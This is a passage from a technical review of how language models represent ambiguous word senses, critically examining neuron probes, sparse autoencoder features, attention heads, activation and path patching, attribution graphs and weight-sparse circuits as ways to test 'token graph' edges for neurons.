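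The SemCor probe's method may also have lowered the score for sense-blind neurons. The 41.9% that Ait Hou and Hwa call near chance is below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common senses. They trained each classifier on all but one of a word's sentences and tested it on the one left out, but they seem to have calculated the selectivity index from all the sentences, including that one.

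Selecting neurons this way can systematically produce wrong answers. Suppose a neuron's activations are 1 and 3 on one sense and 0 and 4 on the other, so both averages are 2 and its index is zero. If the 3 is left out, its sense's average falls to 1, and a classifier that picks the closer average chooses the wrong sense. The same happens when each of the other three sentences is left out, so the accuracy is 0%. The same procedure would favour sense-selective neurons, because their chance differences in the sentences would count as evidence for the sense.

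Neurons that individually carry little information could also identify the sense together, because small differences add up. A neuron with an index of 0.3 counts as sense-blind, and a classifier using it alone would be right about 56% of the time. If 100 such neurons vary independently, their combined index is $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$, and the accuracy rises to about 93%. Real neurons are correlated, so reaching that accuracy could take more of them.

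Correlations between neurons can also help distinguish senses. Suppose two neurons have the activations (5.2, 4.8) and (3.2, 2.8) in two texts about lenders, and (4.8, 5.2) and (2.8, 3.2) in two about riversides. Each neuron's values overlap so much between the two senses that neither neuron is much use alone. But the first neuron's activation is higher than the second's in the texts about lenders and lower in those about riversides, so the sign of the difference identifies the sense in all four.

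The random neurons in the SemCor probe support this explanation. Very few of them can have been sense-selective, yet they reached 68.9%. The score of 83.6% in the Wikipedia test also supports it, but less clearly, because the paper doesn't report the score from always choosing the most frequent sense. A fairer experiment would choose the neurons using one set of sentences, test them on another, and vary the number in each group.

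If the sense is spread over many neurons in this way, token graphs will mostly miss it. Each graph describes one neuron, and a context word that changes that neuron's activation by a small fraction would score far below Neuron to Graph's importance threshold.

In the Wikipedia test, leaving out the less selective neurons improved accuracy only slightly. In GPT-2, it rose from 88.3% with all neurons to 89.8% with the most selective quarter.

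### Removing and editing the neurons

To test whether the model relies on these neurons to distinguish senses, Ait Hou and Hwa ablated groups of neurons by fixing them at their average activations on the target word. They then measured, on sentences with each sense, the model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text less well. The results are for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group. Specificity is the difference between the changes in perplexity for the two senses.

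| Neurons fixed | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating sense-selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. They average the values for sense A (0.66) and sense B (2.52), then divide by the value for sense-blind neurons (0.24). Averaging obscures a large difference between the senses, since the ratio is 2.8 for sense A and 10.5 for sense B. Against random neurons, a more natural baseline, the ratios are 2.1 and 7.9.

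The result for sense A is weak, and much less convincing than the result for sense B. Fixing the neurons selected for sense A changed its perplexity by 0.55, while fixing random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the opposite direction. The table has no error ranges, so either change could be noise.

A more direct measurement supports the distinction between the groups. The intact model gave higher probabilities to words that fit the correct sense, such as "loan" for a financial bank, in 73% of cases. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this share by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for sense-blind neurons. The effect may be weaker in large models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output probabilities three to five times as much as ablating the other groups. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only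 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to change what GPT-2 predicts for one sense of a word without affecting the other. They used ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of a feed-forward layer. Their selectivity score was 0.519 when they edited all neurons, 0.540 when they edited only sense-selective ones and 0.512 when they edited only sense-blind ones. The improvement from 0.519 to 0.540 is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small. Editing only sense-blind neurons scored barely lower than editing all of them, so the results are modest evidence that editing sense-blind neurons causes unintended changes to predictions for the other sense.

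### Sparse autoencoders and ambiguous words

Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the sparse autoencoder features active on an ambiguous word were sense-blind, depending on the layer and model, even though sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the concepts that neurons mix. In layer 8 of GPT-2, for example, an autoencoder with about 32,000 features had 18.6 active features per word on average, of which 2.7 were sense-blind. The abstract describes the 18% to 36% as a share of all features, but the study measured only those active on its ambiguous words.

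A sense-blind feature isn't necessarily a failure. An autoencoder could have one feature for the word "bank" and others for lending and rivers, and all of them could be useful. The word feature would count as sense-blind even though it represents a single thing, the word itself.

The paper's main example of a feature that doesn't distinguish word senses is also unconvincing. Feature 5132 in layer 8 responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". An automatic label links it to intensifying adjectives and adverbs, although it fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa are probably right that the label is wrong. They conclude that the feature encodes word form, but a feature that fires this often can't identify which word is present.

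It more likely has some broader function. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that features that fire very often tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and that many have real roles in the model. When they removed the directions these features cover and trained a new autoencoder, few new frequently firing features appeared. They concluded that these features reflect something in the residual stream and are not just products of the training method.

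Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, developed a test called PS-Eval using 1,112 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs. For each sentence, they find the autoencoder feature that activates most strongly on that word. The autoencoder passes if this feature is the same in both sentences when the word's meaning is the same, and different when the meaning differs.

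Autoencoders with more features did better, up to about 64 times as many features as the model has dimensions. This fits Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that a GPT-2 autoencoder with 128,000 features mixed senses about as often as one with 32,000, which is already about 43 times the number of dimensions. Newer designs reconstruct the model's activations better for a given number of active features, but they did worse on PS-Eval. The original design, which uses ReLU, had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then by autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of top features.

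Minegishi and colleagues used vocabulary projection to check whether the strongest features represent meanings. The results are fairly clear for "space". When the word refers to outer space, in a context about astronauts, the strongest feature promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". When it refers to the space between someone's teeth, the strongest feature promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

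The paper cites the token "park" as evidence that the feature for "ball" in the sense of a dance represents a social gathering. But the feature's top tokens also include "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon", and "park" probably completes "ballpark". The feature therefore seems to respond to the letters "ball" at the start of a longer word rather than to the dance sense. This would still count as a success in the test, because a different feature is strongest for "ball" in the sports sense.

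Minegishi and colleagues also found that autoencoder features differ more between two senses of a word than the model's own activations do. This alone doesn't show that the features separate meanings, because sparse vectors tend to be far apart simply from having few active entries. One would also need to know how much the features differ between two uses of the word in the same sense.

A similar problem affects specificity, which in this test is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different strongest features. As Minegishi and colleagues point out, an autoencoder with random activations gets the highest possible specificity, because its strongest feature is almost never the same twice. They still use specificity to argue that attention is especially good at distinguishing senses. Autoencoders trained on attention outputs had the highest specificity but a lower F1 than those trained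 on feed-forward outputs or the residual stream. Their strongest features may simply change often between sentences, even when the word's meaning stays the same.

The test can also miss information about a word's sense, because it uses only the strongest feature. Suppose "bank" activates a word-form feature at 6 in every sentence, and a lending feature at 4 only in texts about loans. The autoencoder fails the test because the strongest feature is the same for both senses, even though the lending feature distinguishes them. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing all the active features instead.

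## Where in the model ambiguity is resolved

A token graph describes one neuron in one layer, but no single layer determines what an ambiguous word means. The model may first have to combine several tokens into the word. Attention heads then bring in information from the surrounding words over many layers, and the result must reach later words while enough layers remain to use it. The graph of a neuron that activates on "bank" could reflect any of these steps without showing which.

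### Putting a word together

Tokenizers split many words into pieces that mean little separately. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2 7B combines them. They artificially split words that are normally a single token. In the second-to-last layer, they then compared the residual stream at the last piece with the one for the intact word. A cosine similarity near 1 means the model has recovered the word. The pieces "po" and "or" give a vector close to the one for "poor" (0.91), but "err" and "or" give a vector much less similar to the one for "error" (0.48).

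A failure changes what the model predicts. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. When the word is split into "advance" and "d", Llama predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

To find the parts responsible, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching. They copied activations from a successful run of the model into a failed one and measured how much of the gap in similarity this closed. "Poor" and "error" have the same last piece, so any difference at that piece must come through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap for such pairs. "Folder" and "food", split after "fo", have the same first piece. For pairs like these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of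 the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to carry a signal about the earlier piece, which the feed-forward neurons combine with the last one.

The attention effect is mostly specific to word pieces. In a similar test on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words. Layers other than layer 1 also contribute. Removing layer 1's feed-forward output at the last piece lowered the similarity only from 0.95 to 0.78, and words split into six pieces needed information from about layer 6.

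The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested. They took one to five layers in models with rotary position embeddings and five to ten in models that add a learned position vector. All the test words also exist as single tokens, so rare words that are always split into several tokens might behave differently. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) included such words and also found that models assemble them in the early to middle layers.

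### Why an assembled word can still be ambiguous

Combining a word's tokens establishes which word is present but not which meaning it has. Suppose a tokenizer splits "crane" into "cr" and "ane". Once the model has combined them, the vector at "ane" resembles the one the model would produce if "crane" were a single token, but the word could still refer to a bird or a machine. Distinguishing the two meanings requires context, such as the word "nest" or "scaffolding".

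A token graph would draw an edge from "cr" to "ane" in the same way as an edge from "nest" to "ane", since both effects pass through attention and can raise a neuron's activation at the same position. But a neuron that responds to "crane" in either sense would have a strong edge from "cr", because without that piece the word is no longer "crane". Only the edge from "nest" suggests that the neuron distinguishes the senses.

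Most tokenizers mark the tokens that start a new word, so these cases are fairly easy to separate if the graph keeps the marks and the distances between tokens. Neuron to Graph drops the distances from its drawings. The previous section's autoencoder feature for "ball" is probably a real case of this confusion, since it seems to respond to the start of words such as "balloon".

### How far each layer separates the senses

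Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, measured sense information layer by layer in five bidirectional models with 12 layers each. For each sense of a word, they averaged the word's vectors over labelled training sentences. They then assigned each test occurrence to the sense whose average was closest by cosine similarity. The models had no training in disambiguation. These are the F1 scores on SemCor, for senses with at least five examples and with layers counted from 1:

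| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | 46.7 | 63.0 | 69.2 (layer 10) | 67.9 |
| BERT, cased | 41.8 | 62.6 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa | 49.1 | 66.8 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 65.6 |
| ELECTRA | 48.2 | 66.0 | 70.2 (layer 9) | 67.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.0 | 68.6 | 71.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 55.2 |

By layer 4, each model has made 72% to 89% of its total improvement over layer 1. This fits the fall in the lexical ratio with depth, which Ait Hou and Hwa found is steeper in bidirectional models than in left-to-right ones. A neuron in layer 1 therefore receives much less information about a word's sense than one in layer 7, and its graph may lack context edges only because the neuron is in such an early layer.

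Teglia and colleagues conclude that models trained to fill in masked words disambiguate best in late layers, while models trained to spot replaced words (ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3) do so in the middle. The evidence is strong for DeBERTa-v3, whose score drops about 16 points between its best layer and its last. ELECTRA's scores barely change between layers 7 and 11, so the exact position of its peak means little. Teglia and colleagues also don't report a score for always choosing the most frequent sense, so it is hard to judge how good an F1 of 71 is.

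The scores depend heavily on the text. On example sentences from the *Oxford Dictionary of English*, DeBERTa-v3 reached 90.5. Teglia and colleagues ruled out two explanations for the gap between the two collections. Words had about the same number of senses in both, and limiting each sense to five training examples still left a gap of about 17 points. They attribute the gap to the dictionary's examples, which they found to be similar within a sense and very different between senses.

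Their similarity figures don't fully support this explanation. In the dictionary data, the average similarity is 0.83 within a sense and 0.26 between senses in layer 1, compared with 0.69 and 0.18 in layer 7. The gap is wider in layer 1, yet F1 is 73 there and 90 in layer 7, so something other than the gap must account for much of the difference in F1.

Teglia and colleagues used the layer scores to build a smaller disambiguation system. They kept only the first seven layers of DeBERTa-v3, added a classifier, and trained the model to match sentences with dictionary definitions. It scored 79.5 on the standard English test set, the same as a version with all 12 layers, and trained in about 22 hours instead of 38. The last five layers therefore seem to add little for this task.

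### Attention heads that find the clue

In the context-edge formula given earlier, "loan" can affect a neuron at "bank" only if some head attends from "bank" to "loan". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for such heads in the Pythia models, which come with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", for which people had rated how closely the two meanings of "lamb" are related.

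For each pair, they calculated the cosine distance between the model's two vectors for "lamb". They then measured how much of the variation in the human ratings these distances explained ($R^2$). The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, reached 0.15, one with 410 million reached 0.52, and the best, with 6.9 billion, reached 0.60. Agreement among the human raters corresponds to 0.64. In the smallest model, most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps.

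They looked for heads whose attention from "lamb" to "marinated" rose and fell with $R^2$ during training. In the 14M model, they found two, both among the four heads in the third layer. By the end of training, one of them gave the clue 76% of its attention on average. This is weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement, because many things change together early in training. The logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85% of the variation in the 14M model's $R^2$.

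The clue always came directly before the ambiguous noun, so a head that attends to whatever the previous word is would also have looked promising. Rivière and Trott therefore ran three further tests:

| Test | 14M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare attention to the clue with attention to previous words in general | Both heads favour the clue during training, but only head 2 still does at the end | 11 heads favour the clue |
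| Separate the clue from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb" | Head 1 still attends to the clue, but head 2 attends mainly to "of" | Several heads still attend to the clue |
| Use a verb or another noun as the clue | Mostly different heads respond, with little overlap between verbs and nouns | A few heads respond to both |

Neither head in the 14M model passes every test, so neither should be called a general disambiguation head. The 410M model has better candidates, but no one tested whether they attend to "marinated" just as strongly in "marinated pork", where the noun isn't ambiguous. They may help combine any noun with its modifier.

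To test whether the heads matter, the researchers set the weights that determine a head's attention to zero. In the 14M model, doing this to the selected heads lowered $R^2$ by about 21 percentage points more than doing it to other heads in the layer, with $R^2$ measured as a percentage of the intact model's value. In the 410M model, the extra loss averaged less than one point across layers, and there was none in the layer with the best $R^2$. This may be because others of the model's 384 heads do the same job, or because the selected heads contribute little even though their attention reliably follows the clue.

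The location of the heads also depends on the model's random starting weights. Rivière and Trott examined nine more versions of the 14M model, each with different starting weights. Attention to the clue increased at about the same point in training in all of them, but the most attentive head was in the third layer in roughly half and in the fourth in the rest. A token graph for a third-layer neuron in one version may therefore not apply to the others, even if they disambiguate equally well.

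### When later words read the sense

A neuron can separate the senses of "bank" too late for the rest of the model to use the distinction. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, gave Gemma-2-9B prompts that mentioned a fishing rod and then a bank, followed by a question such as "Is it a geographical feature?" They made the task harder by adding unrelated sentences.

The words of the question attended to "bank" mostly in the middle layers, and the model's answer became detectable about halfway through the network. Blocking attention to the clue in the first half of the layers lowered accuracy, but blocking it in later layers had almost no effect. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the model makes mistakes when the words of the question attend to "bank" before its sense is settled.

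To test this, they took the vector at "bank" from a later layer and inserted it into an earlier one, early enough for the model to use it when processing the question. This raised accuracy. They tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted the pair as correct if any combination worked, so some of the gain is due to selection. But adding random noise, also with many attempts, helped far less.

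A token graph for a late neuron could therefore have convincing edges from "loan" and "river" even if the neuron has no influence on how the model answers a later question about the bank. The neuron could still affect the prediction of the word after "bank", which the model makes at that position.

### When the clue comes afterwards

The vector at an ambiguous word in a left-to-right model can't reflect a later clue, as noted at the start. The effect is easy to see with "may" and "must", which have two main senses each. "Alex must be at school" can express an obligation or an inference. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, classified these words by comparing their vectors with the average vector for each sense, much as Teglia and colleagues did. This table gives the share classified correctly, where 0.50 is chance:

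| Model and text | "may", permission | "may", possibility | "must", obligation | "must", inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, single sentences | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, single sentences | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 6.9B, single sentences | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, clear clue beforehand | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When no clear clue comes before the word, the two left-to-right models nearly always end up closer to the sense that is more frequent in written English. RoBERTa does well on the same sentences, which Başar and colleagues attribute to its access to later words, as in "must be" or "may have". RoBERTa was also trained differently from the other two models. Size can't explain its advantage, since Pythia is far larger. GPT-2 doesn't always favor the more frequent sense. In transcripts of speech to young children, it classified only 27% of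 the "possibility" uses of "may" correctly, though there were only 16.

Left-to-right models can still use a clue that comes after an ambiguous word, but only at later positions. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) tested words that could be nouns or verbs, such as "rings" after "some metal". When a clue followed the ambiguous word, the models' continuations almost always fitted the reading it indicated. The clue can't have changed the vector at "rings", so the models must have resolved the ambiguity at the clue or after it.

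In "The bank approved the loan", a left-to-right model processes "bank" before "loan", so the lack of an edge from "loan" to "bank" doesn't show that a neuron active at "bank" can't distinguish the word's senses. The relevant edge may instead run from "bank" as a context token to "loan" as an activating token in another neuron's graph. Studies that measure left-to-right models only at the ambiguous word will also underestimate how well the models handle sentences where the clue comes after that word.

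A model's preference for a word's most common sense can also make a neuron's graph misleading. Suppose a neuron responds to the financial sense of "bank", and the model defaults to that sense unless an earlier word such as "river" rules it out. The neuron would fire on "bank" without any context. Because Neuron to Graph can't record words that lower the activation, its graph would contain only "bank", and the neuron would appear to respond to the word in any sense when it actually responds only to the financial one.

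Repeating the text is a partial remedy. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, gave models each passage twice and took the vectors from the second copy, where every word can attend to the whole of the first. This improved scores on a standard set of tasks by more than 9% on average, without further training. A researcher could build a token graph the same way by measuring the neuron at "bank" in the second copy, but would need to check the graph against ordinary text because some neurons respond to repetition itself.

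## Testing whether an edge is causal

An edge from "loan" to "bank" in a neuron's token graph can stand for four different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| "Loan" tends to come before "bank" when the neuron fires there | Check the pattern on held-out text, which played no part in building the graph |
| Changing "loan" changes the neuron's activation at "bank" | Edit the text and run the model again |
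| "Loan" has this effect through a particular attention head | Change only what passes along that path |
| The neuron changes the model's output | Ablate the neuron, or patch in its activation from another text |

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability research often describes correlations in causal terms. One of their examples is an automatically generated description that predicts when a feature is active on held-out text. The description distinguishes active from inactive contexts, but its accuracy doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role. They also cite work in which automatic descriptions scored well on random structure.

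Collecting more text doesn't settle whether an edge is causal. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observations alone don't determine what an intervention would do. Language models are easy to intervene on, since a researcher can edit any token or activation and run the model again.

### What an edited token can show

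Neuron to Graph draws an edge when replacing a context token lowers the activation enough. This supports the claim that changing the token changes the activation, but only in texts similar to the ones edited. Suppose "loan" always adds 1.8 to the pre-activation of a ReLU neuron at "bank":

| Rest of the text | Pre-activation with "loan" | Without "loan" | Fall in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few neutral words | 2.0 | 0.2 | 90% |
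| Many other financial words | 5.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Many words about rivers | −1.0 | −2.8 | none (zero in both) |

Neuron to Graph would draw the edge in the first case and leave it out in the other two, although "loan" contributes the same amount each time. It also edits shortened texts, where one word tends to matter more than in a full document.

Replacing a word doesn't show which path its information takes through the model. In "the loan from the bank", a head could copy information from "loan" directly to "bank", or an earlier head could copy it to "from" and a later head could copy it from there to "bank". Replacing "loan" affects both paths. An edge calculated from weights specifies a path, but it could be an interference weight that has no effect on ordinary text, so it needs testing too.

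### Following one path

Path patching changes what travels along some paths through the model and leaves the rest alone. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) use it to test claims of the form "only these paths matter, on these texts". They treat the model as if each path had its own copy of the input. The paths in the claim get the original text, and all the others get an edited one. If the claim is right, the result should be the same as when every path gets the original text.

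They mostly apply this to the model's output, but it works equally well for a neuron. Let $x$ be a text with "loan" and $x'$ the same text with "gift" instead. Let $a(x)$ be the neuron's activation at "bank", and $a_P(x, x')$ its activation when only the paths in $P$ get the original text. The proportion explained is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|a(x) - a_P(x, x')|}{\mathbb{E}\,|a(x) - a(x')|}$$

Suppose the activation is 4 with "loan" and 1 with "gift". If it is 3.4 when only one head's path carries "loan", the path leaves 0.6 of the difference of 3 unexplained, so it explains 80%. Because the formula averages over texts, a path can score high even if a different path causes the difference in a few of them.

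A causal test can show that a widely accepted explanation is incomplete and where to look for the missing parts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers. In this account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%.

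Path patching can also isolate the connection between two components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how GPT-2 predicts a year later than one already in the text. To test whether the feed-forward part of layer 10 depends on the attention part of the same layer, the researchers changed only what the attention part passed to the feed-forward part. They patched both the direct route from there to the output and the route through the next feed-forward layer.

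### From the neuron to the output

In 2023, researchers ran an early test of a single neuron's effect on a model's output, using the word "an". They gave GPT-2 Large a prompt about climbing trees and picking fruit. The model predicted "an" with a probability of 64% when the last tree was an apple tree, but predicted "a" when it was a lemon tree. The researchers then reran the lemon prompt with activations copied in from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the logit difference between "an" and "a" this recovered.

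Copying one neuron in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference. Copying the output of the whole feed-forward layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other 5,119 neurons added nothing on balance, though some may have cancelled each other out. The neuron's write vector also has a much larger dot product with "an" than with other tokens. This suggests that the neuron directly raises the logit of "an" rather than lowering that of "a", which would have changed the logit difference in the same way.

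The experiment also shows that "apple" affects this neuron, at least compared with "lemon". If the neuron had the same activation in both prompts, copying that activation from one to the other would have changed nothing. But the researchers didn't trace the path from "apple" to the neuron, and the patching result comes from one pair of prompts. On about 10 million tokens of other text, the model predicted "an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, but this is only a correlation. A similar search found a neuron for "though", but the relationship was much messier, partly because that neuron also promotes "however".

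The "an" experiment restored a neuron's activation, which shows that the neuron is enough to recover half of the difference. To test whether the model needs the neuron, one would replace its activation in the apple prompt with the one from the lemon prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions can give very different results. Their example is an invented circuit, similar to a token graph, in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron there combines the two words and promotes "Prize". The second prompt in their example consists of random words.

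| Part copied | Does copying it into the random text restore "Prize"? | Does replacing it in the original text break the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobel" | no | yes |
| "Peace" | no | yes |
| The head's output | no | yes |
| The neuron's output | yes | yes |

Someone who only restored activations would find the neuron but none of the inputs that make it fire. If either of two words were enough to activate the neuron, the results would be reversed. Restoring either word would activate it, but removing only one would have no effect because the other would still be there.

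### How a test can mislead

An unusual token or activation can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the claim being tested. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation, which fixes a unit at its average activation, can produce combinations of activations that never occur normally. However, they ablate the parts they believe to be irrelevant, so any disturbance will usually make their circuit look worse than it is.

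The padding tokens in Neuron to Graph probably cause the opposite bias, towards edges that shouldn't be there. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend swapping activations between similar prompts instead, which usually keeps the model closer to its normal range.

Natural swaps are limited too, because they only detect what differs between the two texts. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to copy a variable's name, which is the same in both prompts of each pair. Patching between the pair would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Similarly, swapping "loan" for "river" can't detect a contribution from a word that stays the same in both sentences.

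When a researcher removes one component, others may compensate, which hides part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" that become active only after another head stops working. They cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a neuron that normally adds 1 to a logit might lower the logit by only 0.3. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two components do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, while removing both has a large one.

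Compensation is mainly a problem when testing a neuron's effect on the output. If a researcher patches only the direct path from a head to the neuron and measures the neuron itself, no other component receives the change, so none can compensate for it.

Several explanations can predict the same result. If replacing "loan" with "river" lowers the activation at "bank", the neuron may respond to the financial sense of "bank", to any text about money, or to the word "loan" whatever follows it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so only a magnet can tell them apart. The equivalent test for "bank" is a sentence whose topic doesn't match the sense of the word.

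### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view that neurons are too polysemantic to be the units of circuits. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", after which the model has to choose between "are" and "is".

RelP, the gradient method from ADAG described earlier, is used to find the important neurons. It scores each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the logit difference between the two verbs. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the plural sentence and 1 on the singular, and the gradient is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

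The scores only select candidates, so Arora and colleagues test them in the real model by keeping the highest-scoring neurons and fixing all the others at their average activations. They then fix the selected neurons instead and leave the rest alone. A perfect circuit would preserve the whole effect in the first test and none of it in the second. With about 200 neurons, the results were close to perfect on both tests, although the abstract gives the figure as roughly 100. The same neuron at two positions counts as two, so 200 is a tiny share of the total.

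These circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they compared them with the entries of a feed-forward layer's output instead of its hidden neurons. With the older attribution method, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits. Switching to RelP removed the remaining difference. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

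This is good evidence that neurons are reasonable units for explaining a simple behaviour, which supports drawing token graphs for them. It doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. One neuron in the agreement circuit activates negatively on English plural subjects and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". The connections were far less sparse than the neurons. A circuit built from the top 1,000 neurons needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the effect, so most edges probably matter very little.

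Arora and colleagues also found that changing a single neuron can change the model's answer. They asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Graphs of a single prompt

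Researchers often present circuits like these as attribution graphs, which are easy to confuse with token graphs.

| | Token graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | one neuron, many texts | one prompt, many units |
| Nodes | tokens | the prompt's tokens, active features or neurons, and possible next tokens |
| Edge | how a context token affects the neuron | how much one unit directly contributes to another on this prompt |
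| End point | the neuron's activation | the model's prediction |

In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the units are transcoder features. An edge is the source's activation multiplied by its weight to the target, given the attention weights on that prompt. For example, a source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. The graph also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

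As in ADAG, the edges leave out any effect a token has on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after an opening "N". "National" had very little influence in the graph, and they suspect this is because the word mainly affects the output by changing where the model attends.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution graphs as hypotheses to test in the original model. For the question about Dallas, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, as the graph predicted. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues labelled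 and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which makes the result more convincing. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An attribution graph could help build a token graph if it ended at the neuron instead of the prediction. One could trace the neuron's activation in many sentences containing "bank" and keep the edges that recur. Each recurring edge would then come with a path to test, but the test would still require an intervention.

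### Models trained to have simple circuits

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has few connections, so there are fewer edges to test.

The researchers trained sparse models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with a similar pretraining loss. Performance was preserved when they fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, but fell sharply when they removed the circuit itself.

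One of the circuits closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron responds to both kinds, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value. The circuit has 9 of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the model. A token graph for the second neuron would have two activating tokens with opposite signs, and the circuit also shows the path from those tokens to the output.

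The most persuasive test used a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close two lists instead of one, and that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the opposite mistake. The complete model made both mistakes. Predicting new mistakes correctly is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

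The main drawback of these sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics cards are designed for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with added layers that translate between the two. When they changed the quote signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. This result is promising but preliminary, so for now an edge in an ordinary model has to be tested in that model.

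### A test for a "bank" graph

Suppose a graph makes the following claims about a neuron in a left-to-right model. It fires on "bank" in the financial sense, "loan" raises it and "river" lowers it, both through one named head, and it makes "account" more probable than "shore" as the next word. No one seems to have run a full set of tests on such a graph, but one could look like this:

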